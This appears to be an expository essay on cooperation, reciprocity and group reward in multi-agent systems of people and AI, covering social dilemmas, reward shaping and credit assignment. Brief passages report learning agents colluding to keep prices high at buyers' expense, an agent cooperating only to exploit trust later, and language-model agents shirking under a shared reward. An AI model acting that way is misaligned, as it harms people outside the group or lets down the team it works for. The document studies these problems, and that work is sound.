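# Cooperation and group reward in multi-agent systems of humans and AI

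## Cooperation, reciprocity and group reward

In game theory and evolutionary biology, cooperating means giving up some of one's own payoff so that someone else benefits. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) uses the word in this sense. Refusing to do so is defection, and benefiting from others' cooperation while defecting is free-riding. In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by defecting, although all of them would be better off if all cooperated. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) gives fisheries, the atmosphere and public infrastructure as examples. Researchers also study social dilemmas in hybrid groups of people and AI agents, where someone has designed some of the members.

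That designer can aim for the largest total payoff, or for members who keep cooperating and who reciprocate, meaning their cooperation depends on whether others have cooperated. The same measures often serve both aims, but a hypothetical case shows how the aims can diverge.

Suppose four people work alongside one AI agent. Each day the agent can do one job for each person, and each person can do one for the agent. Whoever does a job loses 1 point, and the recipient gains 3. At first the agent helps only those who helped it the day before. One person helps the agent every day and the other three never do, so the group completes two jobs a day, each worth a net 2 points, for a daily total of 4. The designer wants a larger total and changes the agent so that it helps everyone every day. The person who used to help the agent now gets its help anyway, and stops helping. The agent does four jobs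 a day, the people do none, and the daily total rises to 8.

Total payoff has doubled, with the people's share rising from 2 points to 12 and the agent's falling by 4. But the number of people who cooperate has dropped from one to zero, and neither side's help now depends on the other's. Whether this counts as success depends partly on what the group might have become. If all four people had taken up the exchange, the group would have completed eight jobs a day for a total of 16 points. Under the old agent, a person who began to help would have gone from 0 points to 2, whereas under the new one the same person would go from 3 points to 2. The change therefore removed everyone's incentive to start helping and move the group towards that higher total.

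Raising a group's total payoff can sustain cooperation and reciprocity among its members, or it can damage them. The general question is when each happens and how.

### The three games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) defines the four payoffs. If both players cooperate, each gets R (reward), and if both defect, each gets P (punishment). If only one cooperates, that player gets S (the sucker's payoff) and the defector gets T (temptation). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player then does better by defecting, whether the other cooperates (T > R) or defects (P > S). The paper calls the first incentive greed and the second fear. Both players still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because R > P.

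Many authors add the condition 2R > T + S, which *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) lists among the standard assumptions. Under this condition, two players who take turns exploiting each other earn less than two who always cooperate. Nowak drops the condition, so he includes Prisoner's Dilemmas in which players earn the most by taking turns.

The donation game is the simplest Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who cooperates gives up c so that the other player gains b, where b > c. Defecting changes neither player's payoff. The table shows the payoffs for b = 3 and c = 1, alongside a Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs.

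| Player's choice, partner's choice | Player's payoff | Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | Another Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | R | b − c = 2 | 3 |
| C, D | S | −c = −1 | 0 |
| D, C | T | b = 3 | 5 |
| D, D | P | 0 | 1 |

In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other player gains 3. Each cooperative act therefore adds b − c = 2 points to the total, so two cooperators earn 4 points between them, a cooperator and a defector earn 2, and two defectors earn 0. A player still earns 1 point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does.

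*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) shows that in a population of N players, all equally likely to meet one another, a cooperator's average payoff is c + b/(N − 1) lower than a defector's, however many cooperators there are. The b/(N − 1) term arises because cooperators cannot receive their own help, and it shrinks towards zero as the population grows. With b = 3 and c = 1, the gap is 2 points for four players and 1.03 for 101.

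Some studies use a one-sided version, in which a donor chooses whether to help and the recipient makes no move. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), this version is attractive because it rules out returning favours directly, leaving only the question of how an onlooker should judge the donor.

The linear public goods game extends the dilemma to a group of n. Each member either puts 1 point into a common pot or keeps it. The pot is then multiplied by r and shared equally among all members, including the free-riders who kept their point. If k members contribute, a free-rider gains rk/n and a contributor gains rk/n − 1. With n = 4 and r = 2, contributing a point loses the contributor 0.5 but gains the group as a whole 1. If three of the four contribute, each of them gains 0.5 and the free-rider gains 1.5. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) explains why r has to lie between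 1 and n. If r is below 1, contributing doesn't benefit the group. If r is above n, contributing benefits the contributor as well, so there is no dilemma. In between, each member does best by keeping the point, so everyone gains 0, although each would gain r − 1 if all contributed.

In some games, agents move about a simulated landscape, harvesting or cleaning up, and cooperation and defection are courses of behaviour rather than single moves. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the definition of a social dilemma to such games with three conditions: the group does better when an agent follows a cooperative course, the agent may do better by defecting, and all agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) tests for the dilemma in data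 by using regression to check whether contribution is associated with lower payoffs across individuals but higher payoffs across groups.

### Three meanings of cooperation

"Cooperation" can refer to the rate of cooperative acts, the disposition to reciprocate, or the outcome for the group, and research fields differ in which they measure. According to a comparison by Barfuss and colleagues, researchers in complex systems science, which includes evolutionary models, typically judge results by the level of cooperation, while researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning judge them by the total the group earns. The level of cooperation is a suitable measure in the evolutionary models because they build in a single cooperative action, chosen so that more of it means more welfare.

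The cooperation rate is the share of choices that are cooperative. In a hybrid group, researchers have to specify whose choices they are counting. In the opening case, the agent and the four people together make eight choices a day. The designer's change raised the rate for the whole group from two in eight to four in eight, but lowered the rate among the people from one in four to zero.

A disposition is a rule for acting. Nowak writes the rule for a player who remembers one round as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first). An unconditional cooperator is (1, 1, 1, 1). Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is (1, 0, 1, 0). It is reciprocal because its probability of cooperating depends on what the partner just did. Two unconditional cooperators will have the same record as two tit-for-tat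 players who begin by cooperating, until someone defects, by mistake or on purpose.

In *M3-BENCH*, a set of games for testing language models, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn against relying on the cooperation rate or the final payoff alone. An agent may cooperate for several rounds to exploit its partner's trust at a critical moment, and both numbers would look good until then. They propose examining an agent's reasoning and messages as well as its moves.

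Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, distinguish responding to what a partner does from feeling obliged to return it. An AI agent can be built to respond, and a person may respond to it out of self-interest without feeling any obligation. The definition of reciprocity used above covers only the response, which is the part an observer can see.

Group reward is the sum of the group members' payoffs. Many authors call this sum social welfare, but when an outside institution spends money to influence behaviour, social welfare is group reward minus that spending.

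In the donation game, a group's total payoff rises and falls with its cooperation rate, because each cooperative act adds 2 points. Nowak notes that average payoff, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is exactly the cooperation rate. The same relationship holds in the linear public goods game, where every contribution adds r − 1 to the total. Studies of only these two games, with equal costs and benefits for all, will therefore never show a group's total rising while its members' cooperation rate falls, unless something outside the basic payoffs intervenes or the count leaves out some members.

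In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, groups with the same cooperation rate can earn different totals. For example, suppose two groups of four players are each split into two pairs, and half the players in each group cooperate. Under the payoffs in the right-hand column of the table, a group with one pair of cooperators and one pair of defectors earns 8 in total (3 + 3 + 1 + 1). A group in which each pair has one cooperator and one defector earns 10 (0 + 5 + 0 + 5). If T were 4 and S were −1, the second group would earn only 6, less than the first. The total depends on who cooperates with whom whenever T + S differs from R + P.

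The gap can be much wider in games with a threshold. In *Coopshift*'s (2026) version of the volunteer's dilemma, every player receives a benefit B if at least one player volunteers, and each volunteer pays c. The cooperation rate measures players' willingness to supply the benefit, but the group's result also depends on avoiding duplicate costs. If four people play in two teams of two, with B = 4 and c = 1, and two of them volunteer, their total reward is 14 when each team has one volunteer and 6 when both volunteers are in the same team.

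When group reward is a sum, it doesn't reflect how the reward is divided. A group whose four members earn 4 each has the same total as one whose members earn 16, 0, 0 and 0. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0 to nearly 1, is 0 for the equal group and 0.75 for the unequal one. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports the total, the lowest member's return and a "Nash welfare", which is calculated by adding 1 to every return, taking the geometric mean and subtracting 1. The Nash welfare is 4 for the equal group and about 1.03 for the unequal one.

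### Training reward and actual payoff

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes how, at each step, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state. After every step it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

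The discount factor γ directly affects whether an agent learns to reciprocate. Suppose an agent learns from its own payoff and repeatedly plays the donation game against tit-for-tat. If it helps, it loses 1 point now and gains 3 points in the next round, which are worth 3γ now. It therefore has a reason to learn to cooperate only if γ is above one third.

The training reward can differ from the agent's payoff in the game, because the designer chooses it. Suppose two agents meet once, and cooperating costs an agent c = 1 and gives its partner b = 3. An agent trained on its own payoff loses 1 by cooperating, so it learns to defect. If it is trained on the pair's total payoff, cooperating adds 2, so it learns to cooperate. With a shared total, the agent also has to work out how much of the result its own action caused, a problem known as credit assignment. Designers can also combine rewards,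 as in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), where agents train on the payoff from the environment plus an "intrinsic" reward computed from what the players have recently received or expect to receive.

Nobody can write such a function for a person. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) lists what a party in control of part of an interaction can change: what the others observe, who moves first, the rules for payoffs, and how the return is divided. These all influence a person's payoff, but it still depends on what that person and everyone else choose to do. People also decide for themselves how to weigh a payoff. In *Multi-Agent Systems*, Gal and Grosz (2022) point out that people's decisions often do not follow the standard assumptions about maximising utility, and that altruism and selfishness affect which offers people accept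 in a negotiation.

Group reward is meaningful only as a sum of actual payoffs. Suppose a designer adds a training bonus of 5 for every cooperative act. Each act then adds 5 to the agents' training rewards on top of the game's payoffs, but the group is still only 2 points richer. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) accordingly measures group outcomes using the environment's original rewards, not the altered ones. An AI agent's own points belong in the sum if they stand for computing time or its owner's money. If they stand for nothing, the total after the designer's change in the opening case is 12 rather than 8.

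### Where AI sits in a hybrid group

An AI system can be a player in the game under the same rules as everyone else, losing 1 point when it helps someone and gaining 3 when someone helps it. The agent in the opening case is a player of this kind. Its designer controls its behaviour directly, but can affect the other members' behaviour only through their reactions to it.

An AI system can work for one of the players. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an Advisor, which proposes a move that the person may accept or reject; a Coach, which comments on a move the person has proposed; and a Delegate, which acts on the person's behalf. With a Delegate, the cooperation rate recorded for a person reflects the AI's decisions, whereas with an Advisor or a Coach it reflects the person's own decisions in response to the AI's suggestions or comments.

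The dilemma remains even when each player has a machine that serves them faithfully. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls the relation between a person and a machine that serves them "vertical", and the relation among several parties with their own interests "horizontal". If two Delegates each pursue their own person's payoff perfectly and meet once in the donation game, both will defect and both people will get 0.

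Finally, an AI system can be a social planner, which stands outside the game and shapes its rules, recommends who interacts with whom, or divides a shared resource. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that AI agents in hybrid teams already act as teammates and occasionally as managers, so one system may be a group member with some of a planner's powers. A pure planner has no payoff of its own, so its designer must train it on some measure of the whole group. Given the two agents in the opening case, a planner trained on total points would choose the one that helps everybody, because the group would earn 8 points instead of 4. A planner trained on the number of people who cooperate would choose the one that helps only those who help it, because one person would cooperate instead of none.

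## When the largest total payoff does not come from everyone cooperating

In some social dilemmas, a group's total payoff is highest when only some of its members cooperate, so a designer who wants the largest total will aim for less than full cooperation. In the donation game and the linear public goods game, by contrast, the total is highest when everyone cooperates.

### Why studies assume 2R > T + S

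Most studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma exclude such cases by assuming 2R > T + S, so that players score higher by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so each player averages 3 points per round from steady cooperation and 2.5 from taking turns.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls a game "pure" if the players cannot both do better than under mutual cooperation, even by randomising their moves. A symmetric game is pure if 2R is at least T + S. The total payoff rises with each additional cooperator only if T + S is also greater than 2P.

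The ordering T > R > P > S guarantees neither condition. Suppose two researchers share a computer, and each day each of them runs either a small job (cooperating) or a large one (defecting). Two small jobs fit together and are worth 3 points each. A large job run alongside a small one is worth 7, but it crowds out the small one, which is worth 0. Two large jobs slow each other down and are worth 1 each. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The researchers earn a total of 6 points if both cooperate and 7 if only one does.

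An agent trained to maximise the total would therefore choose exploitation over mutual cooperation, regardless of which researcher got the 7. The exploited researcher would have a reason to switch to large jobs, which would raise their payoff from 0 to 1 but reduce the total from 7 to 2. If the researchers take turns getting the 7, the total stays at 7 and they average 3.5 each, which is more than either would get from mutual cooperation.

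Most of that gain depends on coordination. If each researcher independently cooperates with probability p, the expected total is 2 + 10p − 6p², which peaks at about 6.17 when p = 5/6. Randomising adds only about 0.17 to the total from mutual cooperation, while taking turns adds 1.

### How taking turns depends on reciprocity

A researcher who gives way today gets 0 instead of 1, and benefits only if the other gives way tomorrow. Suppose each researcher responds to a missed turn by running large jobs permanently. With a discount factor of γ, giving way is worthwhile if 7γ/(1 − γ²) is at least 1/(1 − γ), or γ ≥ 1/6. Under the same threat, mutual cooperation requires γ ≥ 2/3, because each researcher passes up an immediate gain of 4 every day. In this game, reciprocity therefore sustains turn-taking more easily than it sustains mutual cooperation.

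If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, each then copies the other's last move, so they end up taking turns defecting. This lowers each player's average payoff by 0.5 per round when T = 5, but raises it by 0.5 when T = 7. If one player always cooperates, its partner can defect and get 7 every round, so the partner has no reason to take turns. With T = 7, the two players' total is 7 per round in both cases, so we can't tell from the total whether they are reciprocating.

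People can learn to take turns, though many need time. In Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues' *How individuals learn to take turns*, 24 pairs chose between a freeway and a side road for about 300 rounds. If both took the freeway, each got 0 points. If they split up, the freeway driver got 300 and the other lost 100. If both took the side road, each lost 200. Each person did better on the freeway whatever the other did, but a pair could average 100 points each by alternating. In the first 50 rounds, most people averaged close to 0. By the end, 17 of the 24 pairs had settled into taking turns. In the other pairs, some participants changed roads too rarely for the pattern to start.

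The experimenters had told participants that they could average 100 points with "variable, situation-dependent decisions", so the pairs had some help in discovering this. The game also differs from a Prisoner's Dilemma because two people who both give way get the worst result. Helbing and colleagues expect turn-taking in Prisoner's Dilemmas where T + S exceeds 2R, but they tested this only in simulations.

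Larger groups are much less likely to find the pattern by chance. Helbing and colleagues derive a formula for the average number of rounds before half of a group happens to swap roads with the other half. If each person changes road in one round out of five, this takes 50 rounds for a pair and about 1,670 for a group of four. But when two pairs that had already learned to alternate formed a group of four, they quickly established turn-taking again.

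In *The Coordination Gap*, a simulation study by Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), simple learning agents were worse at taking turns than agents moving at random. Between two and ten Q-learning agents competed for a prize of 100 points, which an agent won only by reaching it alone. If several arrived together, each got a smaller share, and if all did, nobody got anything. The group did best by taking turns. On a scale where perfect turn-taking scores 1, five trained agents scored 0.06, while agents moving at random scored 0.24. Yet the trained agents' total rewards were nearly equal, scoring 0.96 on a fairness measure with a maximum of 1.

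Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the failure partly to credit assignment, because an agent is rewarded for giving way only when its next turn comes. The agents also could not signal whose turn it was. A neural-network version did no better with three agents, but the researchers don't claim the result holds for all learning methods.

Language models have had similar trouble. In a coordination game where each player preferred a different option, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option even when its partner alternated between the options. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a prompting method called SCoT significantly improved coordination. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its failure is weak evidence about current ones.

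### When a group needs only some contributions

Extra cooperation can also be wasteful even when no one is exploited. Suppose five people need three contributions to repair a shared path. Each contributor gives up 1 point, and everyone gains 2 if the path is repaired. If exactly three people contribute, they end up with 1 point each and the other two with 2, for a total of 7. If all five contribute, each ends up with 1 and the total is only 5, because the two extra contributions use up 2 points without adding any benefit. The collective-risk game, which researchers have also studied with AI members, has a similar threshold.

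The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls reaching the threshold with nobody to spare "minimally effective cooperation". Unlike the exploited researcher, a contributor here has no reason to defect, because withdrawing would leave the path unrepaired and reduce that person's payoff from 1 to 0. The two free-riders have no reason to contribute either, because doing so would reduce their payoff from 2 to 1. The arrangement is therefore stable without reciprocity, but the payoffs don't determine which three people contribute. If the five rotate, each contributes in three rounds out of five and averages 1.4 points per round. The two people resting in any round depend on the other three to keep to the rota.

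When people can't see what others are doing, some extra contributions are useful as insurance against missing the threshold. If each of the five contributes independently with the same probability, the expected total is highest, at about 5.5, when that probability is about 0.85 and more than four people contribute on average. At a probability of 0.6, three people would contribute on average, but the group would miss the threshold in nearly a third of rounds and its expected total would be only 3.8. A designer who can coordinate the group should therefore aim for fewer contributions than one who can't.

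Common resources such as pastures are another example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a pasture can support a few cows with almost no damage, so the herders' total payoff is highest when some of them graze and the rest hold back. Measures to discourage grazing could make too many herders hold back, leaving the pasture unused even though it could support some cows.

### Other ways to score a group

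A designer who wants to avoid exploitation can maximise something other than the total payoff, such as the product of the members' payoffs (Nash welfare) or the payoff of the worst-off member. The table applies these objectives to the shared computer and the path, using average payoffs per round where members take turns.

| Outcome | Cooperation rate | Sum | Product | Worst-off member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
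| Computer: both always cooperate | 100% | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Computer: one always exploits the other | 50% | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer: the two take turns | 50% | 7 | 12.25 | 3.5 |
| Path: all five contribute | 100% | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Path: the same three contribute | 60% | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Path: the five rotate | 60% | 7 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

The sum of payoffs can be the same whether some members are always exploited or members take turns. The product of payoffs and the payoff of the worst-off member are both higher under turn-taking, but neither is highest when everyone cooperates. Replacing the sum with either measure therefore removes the conflict between the group's score and the treatment of its members, but not the conflict between its score and its cooperation rate.

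The period over which the designer measures payoffs also matters. When the researchers take turns on the computer, one of them gets 0 in each round, so the product of their payoffs and the worst-off payoff are both 0 for that round. A designer who scored every round separately would therefore prefer mutual cooperation, even though taking turns leaves both researchers better off over time. AI planners that divide a shared resource face similar choices about how to weigh inequality.

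A new objective doesn't change the payoffs either. The researcher who is supposed to give way still gains a point by refusing, so the group still needs reciprocity or enforcement to reach the outcome the designer prefers.

### Fair cooperation through reputation

Members who rarely meet the same partner twice can't take turns, but they can rely on indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with good reputations and receive help from others in return. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, studied whether indirect reciprocity is fair to a minority. They simulated a population with a 90% majority and a 10% minority playing the one-sided donation game. After each move, a social norm assigned the donor a good or bad reputation based on whether the donor helped, the recipient's reputation and whether the two belonged to the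 same group. They measured fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's.

Smit and Santos checked all 256 norms of this kind with every combination of strategies for the two groups. Some norms that treated the groups differently had a stable outcome in which majority members helped only one another and minority members always defected. If people meet at random and make no errors, donors then help in 81% of encounters, yet minority members get nothing. With b = 5 and c = 1, majority members average 3.6 points per encounter, counting both help received and help given, compared with 4 if everyone helped everyone. Full cooperation would therefore be better by all three objectives, but the unfair outcome persists because no individual can do better by changing strategy alone.

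The choice of norm made a large difference. Under "stern judging", donors earn a good reputation by helping someone with a good reputation or refusing someone with a bad one, and a bad reputation otherwise. This norm supported both cooperation and fairness. To test whether agents would learn these outcomes on their own, Smit and Santos trained 50 Q-learning agents, 45 of them in the majority, over 250,000 interactions and repeated the simulation 50 times. With b/c = 10, stern judging came close to the predicted levels of cooperation and fairness, while several other norms that looked good in theory did not. At lower values of b/c, success depended heavily on how many agents started out ignoring group membership and helping only those with good reputations. The model assumes that everyone sees the same reputations, which would be harder to arrange in practice.

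### When cooperation harms people outside the group

A group can also cooperate at the expense of people whose payoffs nobody is counting. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs 2 to make, and each can charge 4 or 8. Ten buyers would pay up to 10, another ten would pay up to 6, and everyone buys from the cheaper seller. If both charge 4, each earns 20. If both charge 8, the second ten buyers buy nothing, but each seller earns 30. If only one charges 4, that seller earns 40 and the other earns nothing. For the sellers this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging 8 is cooperation, and it meets the condition 2R > T + S.

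Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, studied how learning algorithms play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which they note can represent a pricing game with two possible prices. Two Q-learning agents played with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. The researchers tested three values of R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, between 31 and 50, so 2R always exceeded T + S. They combined these with four discount factors and memories of one, two or three rounds, for 36 combinations. They compared the results with data from people playing the same kind of game.

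Like people, the algorithms cooperated more when R was higher and when future payoffs counted for more. They never cooperated when both were low, although people occasionally did. Some learned tit-for-tat, and others learned to repeat a move after a good result and change it after a bad one. No one had programmed them to cooperate. Kasberger and colleagues also describe earlier simulations in which Q-learning agents that set prices often learned to keep them high. If one agent undercut the other, prices fell and then gradually rose again, so a form of reciprocity kept prices high.

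From the sellers' point of view, this is successful cooperation. In the example, raising both prices from 4 to 8 increases their joint profit from 40 to 60. But the buyers' gain, the difference between the most they were willing to pay and what they did pay, falls from 80 to 20, so the total for everyone falls from 120 to 80. If the designer counts the buyers as part of the group, maximising the total means keeping prices low.

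Counting the buyers in the total removes only part of the conflict. When the price rises, the total falls only because ten buyers stop buying. If all twenty would pay up to 10, raising the price would move 80 points from the buyers to the sellers and leave the total unchanged. A designer who objects to that transfer needs an objective that depends on who gets what. Counting the buyers also has no effect on the algorithms as long as each seller trains its own on its own profit.

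## Training agents on a shared reward, in whole or in part

A designer can remove agents' incentive to defect by training them on the group's total payoff. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, did this with 25 agents that met in random pairs to play a donation game, in which an agent that cooperates gives up 1 so that its partner gains 5. The agents all quickly learned to defect when each learned from its own payoff, but they learned to cooperate with everyone when each learned from the average payoff of all 25.

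In more complicated tasks, agents that share a reward often leave the work to others. They may do so because they benefit from shirking, or because they can't tell from the shared reward that their own work is useful.

### Sharing the output and sharing the whole payoff

In 1982, the economist Bengt Holmström showed that if nobody can observe how hard each member of a team works, no way of dividing the whole output among the members can give all of them a reason to work as hard as would be best for the team. A member who works harder makes all of the extra effort but receives only part of what it produces. Economists call this moral hazard in teams.

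The linear public goods game has the same structure. With four players and a multiplier of 2, a player who contributes 1 point adds 2 to the pot and gets back 0.5. To have the right incentive, each player would have to receive the full 2 points their contribution adds. But giving every increase in full to all four players would take 8 points for every 2 in the pot. Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider who keeps the output if the team misses its target.

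A designer can credit each of the four agents with the group's full total, because training rewards don't have to come out of a pot. A contribution then adds 1 point to every agent's training reward, so an agent no longer gains by free-riding.

Splitting the total equally also removes the incentive to free-ride, as long as the total includes everyone's costs. Each agent's training reward is then a quarter of everyone's combined payoffs, and contributing raises it by 0.25. An agent will free-ride if its reward is instead a quarter of the pot minus its own full cost.

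### How a shared total hides each agent's work

Even with the right incentive, an agent has to discover that contributing raises the total. Suppose an agent in the four-player game tries both options while each of the others contributes at random half the time. Contributing adds 1 to the total, but the other players' choices add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.87. The agent needs about 12 rounds to estimate the effect of contributing with a standard error of 0.5. In a group of 101 players, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the agent needs about 400 rounds for the same precision. Dividing the total by the number of players doesn't help, because it shrinks the effect and the noise equally.

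*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes problems with two common ways of training agents on a shared reward. In the first, each agent learns separately from the team's reward. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings may be rewarded for something a teammate did out of sight, and learn to repeat whatever it was doing at the time. In the second, one central learner chooses every agent's action. This avoids some of the confusion, but the number of combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the team may end up with a "lazy agent" that contributes little.

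Sunehag and colleagues illustrate the lazy agent with a two-player football team whose training reward is the number of goals it scores. One player happens to become the better scorer first. The team then usually does worse when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and, without practice, doesn't improve. The team might score more with two good players, but its reward would be lower while the second one learned.

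The weaker player stops trying because its early attempts lower the total, so stronger incentives to maximise the total would not help. This isn't free-riding, because the player saves nothing by holding back and receives the same reward as its teammate.

### Rewarding each agent for its own effect

One solution is to give each agent a "difference reward", which is the group's total minus what the total would have been without that agent's action. Sunehag and colleagues trace the method to Kagan Tumer and David Wolpert. In the four-player game, an agent's difference reward is 1 if it contributes and 0 if it doesn't, whatever the others do, so the other players no longer add noise. The incentive remains correct because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the agent's own choice.

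Difference rewards also discourage wasteful cooperation. In the shared path example, five people need three contributions. If all five contribute, each has a difference reward of −1, because the path would be repaired without that person's contribution and the group would save a point. If exactly three contribute, the total is 7, but without any one of them it would be −2, so each has a difference reward of 9. These rewards add up to 27, far more than the 7 the group earns, so they can't be used to divide the proceeds, though they can still serve as training signals.

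The drawback is that someone has to work out what would have happened without the agent. This is easy in a game with a known formula, but Sunehag and colleagues note that it can be impractical elsewhere because it requires knowing the whole system's state.

Their own method, value decomposition, learns how to assign credit from the team's reward alone. For two agents, it assumes that

Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂),

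where h is what an agent has observed, a is its action, and Q is an estimate of the team's future reward. After each step, training compares the sum with the reward the team actually received and adjusts both parts to reduce the error. Agent 1's part can depend only on what agent 1 sees and does, so it cannot easily track rewards that vary with something else. Over many episodes, rewards that reliably follow agent 1's own actions therefore end up in its part. After training, each agent simply chooses the action with the highest value in its own part, which also maximises the sum.

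Sunehag and colleagues tested value decomposition on seven versions of three two-player tasks in small mazes, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes each. It clearly outperformed both separate learners and a central learner. In one task, Fetch, the team earned 3 points when either agent picked up an object and 5 when it delivered one. Each agent's value estimate generally rose before its own pick-ups and deliveries, although the reward did not show which agent had earned it.

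In a version of Fetch with a single narrow corridor, the method did not stop one agent from becoming lazy unless the two shared network weights. The tests also involved only two agents. In addition, a sum of separate estimates cannot represent every task. On the shared path, for example, a contribution is worth making only if exactly two other people contribute, and separate estimates cannot capture this if the agents can't see one another's choices.

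### Lazy agents among language models

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which two language-model agents solve mathematics problems through conversation. A "meta-thinking" agent plans each step and a "reasoning" agent carries it out. They use the same underlying model with different instructions and learn from a single reward for a correct final answer. Neither can gain at the other's expense, so moral hazard cannot explain the laziness.

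After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank message or just summarised what the planner had written. To measure each agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one message at a time and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

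The pair scored 75.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems before training and 74.4% afterwards. An instruction to avoid trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%. These differences are only a few problems, so the influence measurements are better evidence of laziness than the scores are.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training method, which divides each turn's learning signal by the number of turns in the conversation. Suppose two conversations begin the same way and reach the correct answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn gets half the signal in the short conversation and a sixth in the long one, so training pushes the model towards the short conversation three times as strongly. Conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so training favoured laziness. The researchers argue that the bias also favours short conversations after wrong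 answers, but under their formula a short failure would be penalised more strongly than a long one, so their explanation is more convincing for successful conversations.

To remedy this, they stopped dividing by the number of turns and added a reward for messages that influenced the next one, with influence averaged over similar messages in other conversations. They also trained the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when doing so made the model more confident in a correct answer or less confident in a wrong one. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

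| System | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, no further training | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Two agents, shared reward (ReMA) | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| One agent, trained alone | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, with the remedy | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Training on a shared reward improved the pair's average score, but the pair still did worse than one agent trained alone until the researchers applied the remedy. In tests of the smaller model on four benchmarks, leaving out any part of the remedy lowered every score, and leaving out the restarts lowered scores the least. Some of these benchmarks are very small. On one with 30 problems, the largest drop was from six correct answers to four. The ability to restart also helps an agent recover from its own mistakes, so curing laziness doesn't account for all of the improvement.

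### How much of its own payoff a player can keep

An agent can have reason to cooperate even if its reward gives the other players' payoffs less weight than its own. In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, a contributor loses 0.5 points and each of the other three players gains 0.5. If an agent's training reward is its own payoff plus w times the sum of the others' payoffs, contributing changes that reward by −0.5 + 1.5w, which is positive when w is above 1/3.

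Players can create the same incentive by exchanging part of their payoffs. Suppose each player keeps a share s of its payoff and divides the rest equally among the other three. Contributing then changes a player's final payoff by −0.5s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 − s. If everyone keeps half, a player breaks even by contributing, and if everyone keeps less than half, the player gains. At the break-even share, a player also receives a sixth of each other player's payoff, so another player's payoff counts for a third as much as its own.

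The table shows the effect of contributing under different arrangements. In each case, the weights on all four players' payoffs add up to 1.

| What the player receives or learns from | Weight on own payoff | Weight on each other player's payoff | Effect of contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Three quarters of its own, the rest exchanged | 0.75 | 0.083 | −0.25 |
| Half of its own, the rest exchanged | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0 |
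| 0.2 × its own + 0.8 × the group average | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| The group average | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.25 |

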